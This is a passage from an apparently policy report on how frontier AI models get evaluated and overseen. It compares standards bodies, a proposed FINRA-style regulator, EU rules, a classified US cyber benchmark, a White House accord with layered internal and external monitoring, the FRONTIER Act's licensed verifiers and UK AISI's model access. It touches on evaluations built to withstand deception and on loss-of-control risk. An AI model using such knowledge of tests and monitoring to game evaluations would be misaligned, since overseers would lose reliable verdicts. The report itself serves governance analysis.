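The same reasoning should apply to the standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act, once the Commission formally recognises them. Small developers and outside researchers could then read the requirements without paying. But the court ruled on access to documents and did not abolish copyright in standards. Free access to a standard also wouldn't give evaluators access to any secret benchmark it requires them to use.

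### Access to the model

A patent licence or a copy of a benchmark is of little use to an evaluator without adequate access to the model. Dangerous-capability tests may require a version without safeguards, a large token budget or records of what the model did. Developers control this access through their own computers and contracts rather than through patents, so a FRAND promise about patents doesn't oblige them to grant it.

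An evaluator that has spent months adapting its tools to one developer's systems is in a similar position to the users of suite A. The developer may ask it to publish later, narrow the test or remove an awkward finding. If the evaluator refuses, it risks losing access and much of the value of its work. This kind of hold-up is difficult to observe from outside because the developer gets a change in the report rather than money, and the contracts are usually private.

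Unequal access can also make results harder to compare, even when evaluators agree on everything else. No agreement between UK AISI and CAISI could have removed the limits that Kimi K3's hosting put on their tests. Open weights help because a developer can't take back a copy an evaluator has already downloaded.

Anthropic's promise of permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators is a step towards terms fixed in advance. ETV Bharat reproduces the announcement, in which the company's chief executive calls the commitment unilateral. Anthropic could adopt it quickly because nobody else had to agree, but the company can also interpret it alone. "Employee-level access" is less exact than the promise behind the N-Data dispute, which specified a price and a technology, because employees in different jobs have very different access.

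A standards body could turn such promises into a common rule. SAFA, for example, could require its members to give every accredited evaluator the same minimum access, with a list of what that access includes and an independent person to settle disputes. But the companies that control access would also write the rules on it, and those rules wouldn't bind developers who didn't join.

Evaluators can also have leverage over developers. If a law barred a developer from releasing a model until one particular evaluator approved it, each week of delay could be very expensive, so the evaluator could charge far more than the test was worth. Accrediting at least two evaluators for each required test would limit this, but only if they could all use the same held-out questions or the regulator accepted different tests.

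## Which rules of a standards body favour agreement

The rules of a standards body affect both whether its members agree on a protocol and whether anyone outside the body then uses it. A rule that makes one of these more likely can make the other less likely.

Suppose each of twelve developers independently has a 90% chance of supporting a draft protocol. If all twelve must agree, the draft passes only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). If three of them form their own body under the same rule, it passes 73% of the time, but at most three developers use it. If the twelve decide by a two-thirds majority, the draft passes more than 99% of the time. Even if every outvoted member ignores the result, nearly eleven developers use the protocol on average.

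Real committees do better than this when a decision must be unanimous, because they redraft the proposal after a "no" vote. They may do worse under majority voting, because the developers who vote against a test may be the ones whose models most need it.

### What Hassabis proposed

The design Hassabis published in July 2026 covers many of these rules, some only briefly. The new body would write the assessment protocols and run the tests, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs on anything related to national security. It would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier" and so need a review. Independent experts would sit on the board with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that the independent members should hold a majority.

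Developers would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would revise its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. It would consult the developers on the early tests and later build its own held-out tests. Once the protocol had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before release in the US.

"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer could submit a model three days before release and still comply. A month is enough for preliminary cyber tests like those on Kimi K3, but a study of how much a model helps people with laboratory work would probably take longer.

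Hassabis doesn't explain how the board would vote, whether a developer could appeal, or what would happen to a model that failed during the voluntary stage. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, calls enforcement the least developed part of such proposals and suggests rules to fill many of the gaps. Hassabis may now have more time to work out these details. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy, though he remains chair of Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

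### How FINRA works under the SEC

FINRA, the model for this design, writes rules for US brokerage firms, examines the firms and disciplines those that break the rules. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* reports that FINRA oversaw 3,249 firms at the end of 2024 and that their fees make up its budget. In practice, most brokerage firms must join FINRA to do business. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

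FINRA usually needs the SEC's approval to change a rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC publishes the proposed change, invites comments and has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings. It can extend this period by 45 days. Formal proceedings can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change takes effect. Some changes, such as new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

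The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself. PolicyRisk's summary of the same law, *Title 15, §78s*, says the SEC can overturn disciplinary decisions and remove a self-regulator's officers.

Congress gave the SEC this power in stages. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the industry to lead while the government kept a loaded "shotgun" behind the door. Self-regulation turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over rules and discipline. This made FINRA's predecessor more accountable, but it also brought some of the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. An AI body that could block a release would probably face the same pressure for more government control.

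### Who may join

A small body can agree more easily, but outsiders have less reason to follow its rules. Compulsory membership reduces this trade-off because every developer must follow the rules and so has a reason to help write them. Thomas would make membership compulsory for anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ basic calculations, which only a handful of current models reach. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposes a FINRA-style body, would also allow this threshold at first. Google wants to replace it quickly with a test of what a model can do, because computing power is a poor measure of risk.

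Whoever sets the threshold decides who bears the costs and who gets a vote. Thomas would leave it to the supervising agency, because existing members could set it to suit themselves. Hassabis would have the body itself set it, and 李 reports the same plan for SAFA. SAFA's three founders could then decide which of their competitors their rules cover.

Critics fear that such a body would keep new companies out. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Thomas would include start-ups that train very large models, so that they are represented, and argues that taking part costs little compared with frontier computing power. The exemption helps a young company until its models reach the frontier. The company then has to follow rules it had no vote on.

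FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* reserves three board seats for small firms, one for a mid-size firm and three for large ones. With a reserved seat, a small AI developer would hear about a rule early enough to object, though it couldn't block the rule.

Thomas would bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them a vote, partly because their staff couldn't get the security clearances that some tests require. This makes it easier for the body to agree on rules but harder to get them adopted abroad. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an international arbiter. They recommend reserving seats for allied governments.

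### How votes are counted

In 2007 the parent committee of ISO and IEC's AI committee voted on Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for office documents. Approval required at least two-thirds of participating countries' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all national votes against. The draft failed on both counts, with 53% in favour and 26% against. After revisions, it passed in 2008 with 75% in favour and 14% against.

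The super-majority rule gave the draft's supporters a reason to answer objections, which probably improved the draft. But ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, so their members' second formal agreement left users with two standards for the same job.

The same contest showed how companies can exploit open membership. Shortly before Sweden's national committee decided how to vote, a group of companies joined it, many of them Microsoft partners. The Swedish standards institute later annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once. A waiting period for new members would make this tactic harder but would also delay newcomers who have good reasons to join.

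In a body as small as SAFA, the formal voting rule may matter less than the right to leave. Two of the three founders could outvote the third, but the third could then leave, and SAFA would lose much of its credibility. Each founder would therefore have something close to a veto, whatever the voting rule. A majority vote would matter more if membership were compulsory.

### Who sits on the board

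Independent board members can break a deadlock between developers, much as the neutral participant does in Farrell and Simcoe's model, and can make the body's decisions more credible to outsiders. FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Its board currently has 11 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for its chief executive, so public governors make up half of it. If the industry governors vote together, they need only two more votes for a majority of all 22 members. Hassabis wants an independent majority, which would go slightly further.

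A majority of public governors doesn't guarantee a board's independence. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* raises concerns about some of FINRA's public governors and proposes an alternative slate. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so its members have an interest in a tougher FINRA, but the SEC has also acknowledged that self-regulation has an "inherent potential" to favour the industry.

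The problem may be worse in AI, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. One of the reported candidates for SAFA's scientific adviser sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. FINRA's public governors can't have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer, and a similar rule for AI would probably bar this candidate from an independent seat. However, an adviser might not have a vote.

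Thomas would have the developers elect industry governors jointly, because a board with one seat per company could become too large to work well. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. This would stop either group from packing the board, but it would also let either group keep a seat empty. Thomas thinks the governors would mainly need good judgement and the standing to resist pressure. They wouldn't need to be eminent scientists, since staff would draft the rules and run the tests.

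Board seats also influence which risks the body tests for. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Nguyen and colleagues would add public-interest groups to the board, because the public may not trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Covering more issues would probably win the body more outside support, but it would give members more to disagree about.

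### Who pays

Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the standards body's money, partly so that it can attract leading technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost about $100 million a year before any spending on computers.

A company that pays a large share of the budget has influence even without a vote. If the three founders paid equally for SAFA, any of them could threaten to withdraw a third of its income. FINRA gets an average of 0.03% of its fee income from each firm. Large firms pay more than that, but losing one would still matter much less, and a firm that left would usually have to give up its business. The most reassuring feature of FINRA's funding is that it is spread across many firms, which isn't possible in an industry with so few companies.

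Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding with credit ratings, where the companies that issue securities pay for the ratings. That arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits best if developers can choose among several evaluators. A single body with compulsory fees has less reason to please any one developer, although it may still be lenient to all of them.

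There are several ways to weaken the link between money and decisions:

- Nguyen and colleagues would use only non-industry money to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, under multi-year agreements that also guarantee access to models.
- Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer would then provide a large share of the budget.
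- The Frontier Model Forum's founders used an intermediary for an earlier research fund. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reports that the Meridian Institute would distribute the money with advice from outside experts, grant specialists and company representatives.

Funding from neutral sources would improve a standards body's credibility the most, but there may not be enough of it. A body that can't afford good engineers or enough computing power will produce worse tests, however independent it is.

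### Who holds the tests

If a standards body has its own held-out tests, its members needn't argue over whose tests to use, but they must accept results they can't check. The body could let an outside panel inspect disputed questions, though this would slightly raise the risk of leaks.

Secrecy also makes adoption abroad harder. Nguyen and colleagues warn that early access to every frontier model would make the body a major target for spies, and that some of its findings would be sensitive national security information. They suggest publishing ratings, giving developers confidential findings and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities. A foreign regulator would then see the rating but little of the evidence for it.

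The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could help standards bodies agree. They range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should withstand deception. A regulator could accept only results above a certain level, without seeing the secret questions, if it trusted whoever assigned the level.

Under Google's proposed "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, auditors would at first check once a year whether each developer had followed its own published safety framework, and would report confidentially to the FARO. This is easier to agree on because no company would have to change its thresholds. But two companies could pass under different definitions of danger, and outsiders couldn't compare the reports. Google wants to move to audits against common standards later.

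The Cato Institute would instead divide the work among specialised bodies. One for cyber-security might answer to the federal cyber-security agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. Specialists in one field might agree faster than a general committee, and the split wouldn't fragment the results because each body would cover a different risk. The Cato Institute also wants evaluators within a field to compete, which could lead to incompatible tests and forum shopping. To limit this, CAISI would set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

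### How often the tests change

ISO and IEC review their standards at least every five years, which is too slow for tests that models can outgrow in months. Quarterly revision would also lower the stakes of each decision, because a developer that loses an argument could try again three months later. In a simple war-of-attrition model, cutting the life of a decision from five years to three months makes the deadlock a twentieth as long. But members might repeat the same argument every quarter, so the total time they spend on it might not fall. Keeping the old test in force until members agree on a new one would avoid gaps, but it would give developers who do well on the old test a reason to stall.

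FINRA's approval process would fit badly with this schedule. The SEC normally has to wait at least 30 days after publishing a change before approving it. A contested change can take 240 days, by which time the AI body should have revised the test twice more. An overseer could solve much of this problem by approving the method for updating tests and letting the staff replace individual tasks. Congress could let these replacements take effect immediately, as FINRA's administrative changes already can.

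Frequent changes to the tests also make it harder to compare models over time. Running the old and new tests together for three months would help evaluators convert scores between them, but it would roughly double the amount of testing in that period.

The rules must also settle whether the body may relax a standard. A rival plan for a federal regulator, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would never let standards fall below a level already set. Developers then couldn't reverse earlier concessions, but they might resist a strict threshold more strongly at the start, because nobody could lower it if the test turned out to flag harmless models.

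### Whether developers can appeal

A right of appeal can make agreement easier, because it makes it safer to join a body whose decisions might go against you. Appeals can also delay a standard, even when they fail. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully against the approval of Office Open XML, which delayed its publication by several months.

For AI, Thomas proposes an appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A dispute between FINRA and the brokerage firm Alpine Securities shows why the middle step matters. On 22 November 2024 (Sidley, *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review*, 2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA may not expel Alpine until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review has run out (Carlton Fields, *Piecing Alpine Together*). One of the three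 judges would have invalidated FINRA's activities altogether. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, which left FINRA's structure intact (Carlton Fields, *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*).

Blocking an AI model could harm a developer almost as much as expulsion harms a brokerage firm. If the developer has to wait for the appeal, it may win only after newer models have overtaken its own. If it can release the model in the meantime, any harm the model causes may come before the decision. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set deadlines and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Such a release could work for a model that stays on the developer's computers, but not for one with open weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

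### What follows a failed test

Serious consequences for failing a test make a standard matter more to outsiders, but they also make it harder for members to agree. Developers can accept a strict threshold without losing much if failure leads only to a critical paragraph in a report, but they have reason to fight over every detail if it keeps a model off the market.

Hassabis's plan to start with voluntary reviews could help developers agree while the stakes are low. But developers know the reviews may become compulsory, so they may bargain hard from the start. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants a precise plan for making the system compulsory. Publishing such a plan would give the public more confidence, but it would also remind developers what they stand to lose.

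FINRA's record partly supports critics who expect weak enforcement. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay its fines than to comply fully with its rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, while the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, and one year is a short trial, so this evidence is only suggestive. FINRA is also moving certain firms from four-year to six-year examination cycles, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*.

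Thomas replies that developers will want the body to examine their rivals, and that a supervising agency could punish the body for neglecting its duties or act against a developer directly. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency handled suspensions and large fines. The argument about rivals is weaker when only a few companies lead the industry, because each might go easy on the others in the hope of similar treatment. The agency's powers are probably the better safeguard.

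Google would also let a company address problems before the auditor finishes its report. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but the final report should still record what the auditor originally found. Otherwise, a company that repeatedly makes dangerous mistakes and fixes them could look as careful as one that never makes them.

### What SAFA would lose without a public overseer

Stan reports that SAFA's founders also used FINRA as their model, but SAFA wouldn't have the government supervision that makes FINRA's rules binding. It would then share the Frontier Model Forum's weaknesses, which a Lawfare article identifies as a lack of legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Because membership would be voluntary, a developer could leave if it disliked a decision.

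An overseer also gives members a reason to agree. Thomas expects that a self-regulator under no pressure would write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. A federal regulator can order the body responsible for US grid reliability to propose a standard on a particular subject. The SEC can go further and change a self-regulator's rules itself. If SAFA's members deadlock, no agency will have the formal power to do either. The members would also lack the antitrust exemption for safety coordination that Thomas wants Congress to create.

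In return, SAFA would be free to replace a test overnight without waiting for approval. A constitutional objection to FINRA would also have little force against SAFA. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA exercises executive power without properly appointed officers, but SAFA would be a voluntary body that only publishes protocols and tests models with their developers' consent.

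Freedom from political pressure is another possible advantage. Thomas accepts that any supervising agency would now follow the party in power, because the president can remove its leaders at will. But FINRA's experience doesn't suggest that supervision is the main problem. PIABA's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* reports that witnesses at a recent congressional hearing generally wanted FINRA to stay independent but thought the SEC should oversee it more closely.

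SAFA could recover some of these losses through a contract in which its members agree to accept an independent arbitrator's decisions, publish failed tests and give a year's notice before leaving. This would make their promises more credible, but it wouldn't bind Meta or any other company that didn't sign.

### How five bodies compare

SAFA's founders haven't publicly settled most of these rules. In the table, "unknown" marks rules that neither they nor press reports have described.

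| Rule | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | NAAIMES | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA (planned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may join | National standards bodies | European national standards bodies | Governments and their institutes | Frontier developers, voluntarily | Undecided |
| Who decides | National members; two-thirds in favour and at most a quarter against | National members, with votes weighted by country | Members, by consensus | Member companies | Unknown |
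| Who pays | National members; sales of standards | Mainly national members and European public funds | Member governments | Member companies | Unknown |
| Who holds the tests | Outside laboratories and companies | Outside laboratories and companies | Members' own institutes | Members and outside evaluators | Undecided whether SAFA will run tests |
| Revision | Review at least every five years | Review at least every five years | New guidance in February and July 2026 | New reports over time | Unknown |
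| Appeals | National members can appeal | National members can appeal | No binding verdicts to appeal | No binding verdicts to appeal | Unknown |
| After a failed test | Customers, certifiers or regulators decide | Certifiers or public authorities decide | Each government decides | Each developer decides | Powers not yet set out |

None of the four existing bodies decides whether a developer may release a model that fails a test. Their members can therefore agree on a method even if they disagree about what should happen to a dangerous model. The body that Hassabis proposed would eventually have to settle both questions. SAFA may be able to avoid the second only by leaving it to each developer.

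## How governments tip the choice

A government can change which protocol developers prefer without improving any of the tests. In the two-developer game described earlier, a split was the only stable outcome when regulators accepted either protocol. Each developer got 2.5 from its favourite, and developer 2 would have got only 2 by joining developer 1 on protocol A. If a government imposes a fine of more than 0.5 for using protocol B, developer 2 does better with A, and sharing A becomes the only stable outcome. A reward of the same size for using A has the same effect.

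If a second government offers an equal reward for using B, the two rewards cancel out for a developer that sells in both countries, and developers split again. A developer that wants both rewards has to run both tests. Government rewards can therefore lead developers within one country to use the same test while dividing developers across countries.

### From legal requirements to permission to cooperate

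Governments can tip the choice most directly by requiring a standard by law. In 1987 the European Community ordered its members to reserve radio frequencies for a single digital mobile phone system, which became GSM. European operators then had little choice, and customers could use their phones across borders. The US let operators choose, and they split between GSM and incompatible alternatives. This contributed to the worldwide stalemate in mobile phones that Farrell and Simcoe describe.

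A government can also name a standard without making it compulsory. The law sets a goal, and regulators presume that anyone who follows the standard has met it. Other methods remain legal, but a company that uses them has to prove that they are good enough. Suppose a developer's own test costs €1 million, the official test costs €1.3 million, and proving that its own test satisfies the law costs €0.5 million. The developer will choose the official test, because the proof costs more than the €0.3 million it would save by keeping its own.

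Governments can also favour a protocol by buying only products that have passed it. US federal agencies may use only encryption products that meet FIPS 140, a NIST security standard. ISO and IEC later built an international standard on FIPS 140, and NIST's current version refers to the international one. A purchasing rule in one country helped create a shared protocol. A similar rule for AI would put less pressure on a developer that sells mostly to the public.

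A government that runs tests itself gives developers a reason to prepare for its methods, but several governments may do this at once. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to UK AISI but objected that its methods and those of its US counterpart were not standardised. A government can also let competitors agree on a protocol among themselves, which antitrust law might otherwise make risky.

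### Why some countries have more influence at ISO

When countries need a common standard, those whose companies already follow something close to it have less to change. Mattli and Büthe (2003) argue in *Setting International Standards* that whether a country has to adjust depends on how well its own system for writing standards fits the international one, rather than on economic power or technical merit alone.

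A typical European country has one national standards body, which represents it at ISO and tells companies about proposals. The US has hundreds of competing private standards organisations, and ANSI, which represents the country at ISO, has limited power to coordinate them. Mattli and Büthe argued that European companies therefore tend to hear about proposals earlier and arrive with an agreed position. By the time American companies object, the committee may already have settled the main choices.

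NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page about CAISI under its new name, lists ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among the center's tasks. But the US has one vote in ISO and IEC's AI committee, like any other participating country. It can gain influence by submitting good drafts early, as NIST does with its "zero drafts". China may be better placed than the US to present one position because the Chinese state coordinates standards work closely.

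The theory fits formal standards better than frontier evaluation. Government institutes and companies do most of the work on dangerous-capability tests, and influence over those tests depends more on access to the models and skill in testing them. The US has the advantage in both. Mattli and Büthe also studied an earlier period, when the disputes were mainly about ordinary products.

### European law and the Code of Practice

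The EU presumes that high-risk AI systems comply with its legal requirements if they follow a harmonised standard that covers those requirements. This applies once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so JTC 21's delays have postponed the presumption.

Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. A developer whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. It therefore requires standardised protocols while evaluators still disagree about tasks, scoring and thresholds.

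Until a harmonised standard is available, developers can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in another way.

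The Code aligns developers most closely on which risks to assess. All signatories to the safety chapter must consider four: loss of control over a model, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also make a serious effort to draw out a model's full capabilities and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. But each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore both comply while running different tests and applying different thresholds.

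Supervision could narrow these differences. Signatories send reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office, whose staff can compare methods that outsiders never see. If the staff keep asking developers for the same kind of evidence, a de facto standard could develop without a new law. The Commission gained the power to fine developers under these rules in August 2026, so developers now have more reason to comply with its requests.

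### The classified US cyber benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it.

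Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement. It still gives US developers a strong reason to care about the NSA's test, because the government had frozen Anthropic's models that same month, which showed it was willing to intervene.

A classified test has the advantages of any held-out test, but it can't become a shared international protocol because most foreign institutes and independent evaluators can't see it. If UK AISI and the NSA reached opposite conclusions about a model, outsiders couldn't find out why.

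The order also gives the NSA a large role in setting the threshold and deciding which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that, as a result, nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The change could improve the test considerably, but it wouldn't make the results easier for other countries to use.

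CAISI's evaluations are separate from the classified process. CAISI leads the government's unclassified work on cyber-security, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so in cyber-security two parts of the government may test the same model. They could divide the work, with CAISI publishing general findings and the NSA handling details too dangerous to publish. They could also give a developer conflicting verdicts, and the order doesn't specify which should prevail.

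CAISI's purpose has changed as well. When the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it gave it more responsibility for AI's commercial potential while keeping its work on safety, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. CAISI's listed tasks now also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. That makes it an awkward partner for some other institutes, because it can help them write voluntary guidance but may oppose them if they try to make that guidance mandatory.

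### Six companies and their auditors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader than the executive order but less specific. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

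*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, but the signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

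| What each company will do | By when |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce when its technical safety controls will be ready | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

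These dates make it more likely that the companies will act, but not that they will all act in the same way. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

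Suppose there are three equally good ways to audit a model's safety controls, and each of the six companies picks one at random. The chance that all six pick the same one is 3 × (1/3)⁶, or about 0.4%. On average, five of the fifteen pairs of companies would match. Real companies talk to one another and some may hire the same auditor, so they would probably match more often. But their existing procedures differ, and each company would like its auditor to accept its own.

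Companies don't need to share an auditor for their results to be comparable. Large US companies hire different accounting firms, yet investors can compare their accounts because the companies all follow the same accounting rules. An AI auditor who checks whether a company's controls work "as intended" has no such rules to apply and must judge each company against its own intentions, which may be much less demanding at one company than at another.

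The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could eventually produce a common audit method, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could present their plans for SAFA there. But Meta and Nvidia, whose heads opposed the federal plan for a standards body, would also attend. A method acceptable to all six might cover only definitions and reporting, where agreement is easiest.

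### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would turn some of the same ideas into law. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", or verifier, for continuing assessment. The requirement would cover companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

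An organisation applying for a licence would submit its own benchmarks, metrics and methods to a new official in the Commerce Department. The official would approve them if they were good enough and would set minimum requirements for all assessments. The bill therefore requires developers to undergo an assessment but allows several protocols.

How far the protocols differed would depend mostly on these minimum requirements. If the requirements covered token budgets, repeated attempts and reporting, the verifiers' results might be fairly comparable. If they specified only "adequate" testing, a developer could look for a verifier whose method suited its model. The official could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, which gives verifiers a reason to be strict. But a lenient verifier may keep its reputation for a long time if disasters are rare,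 as in Lerner and Tirole's model.

The bill's threshold leaves verifiers a lot of discretion. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model is worth $20 billion to society and that it might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If one puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% and the other at 3%, the first calculates an expected harm of $5 billion and passes the model, while the second calculates $30 billion and fails it. Neither probability comes directly from a benchmark, so identical tests would not settle the disagreement.

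Supporters see the variety as an advantage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted licensed verifiers, argues that a law fixing one method would soon be out of date, while competing organisations can keep improving theirs. This is a good argument against putting a token limit in a statute, but a less persuasive one against letting the Commerce Department set and regularly update common rules for counting attempts, since verifiers could still invent better tasks.

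The bill would also give verifiers 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce if they think it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

By early December the bill's future was uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but to enact legislation they will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

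### Other proposals in Congress

Some Democrats want the government to do more of the testing. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a SAFE AI Act with a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would favour one protocol more strongly than licensed verifiers would, because every developer would face the same public tester. It would also make any mistakes by NIST more consequential.

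Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that also includes federal testing. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a federal AI centre by statute. CAISI has changed its name twice without a vote in Congress. A centre with a legal mandate would be harder for a later administration to redirect, so other institutes could plan joint work with it more confidently.

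### State laws and federal pre-emption

California and New York both regulate frontier developers, but neither prescribes a test. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, what thresholds they use, how they involve outside evaluators and how they take account of national and international standards. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), requires developers to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

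These laws make protocols easier to compare without making them the same. A developer could publish one framework and use it in both states. Their references to outside standards could matter later, because a developer that ignored widely accepted guidance would have to explain itself publicly. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision, so NAAIMES's voluntary guidance could gain practical force in the US without Congress naming it.

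California may go further. Fladgate reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend, within two months, ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. He also wants Congress to adopt California's framework as a national minimum.

Congress could prevent states from creating conflicting tests by pre-empting, or overriding, their laws. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes pre-emption as the part of the wider legislative package that drew the most opposition. Under Trahan's reported rewrite, federal law would override only weaker state laws. California could then add a stricter test, and developers would have to satisfy both it and the federal rules. Some results would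 still be comparable if California reused the federal methods.

### Britain's dependence on access

UK AISI has more testing experience than most government institutes, but developers have no legal duty to submit their models to it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 after US bodies had tested it, but without giving AISI access beforehand. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had finished. A US official told Politico that this policy applied to every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

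Access partly recovered in October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was by then testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume its access is permanent.

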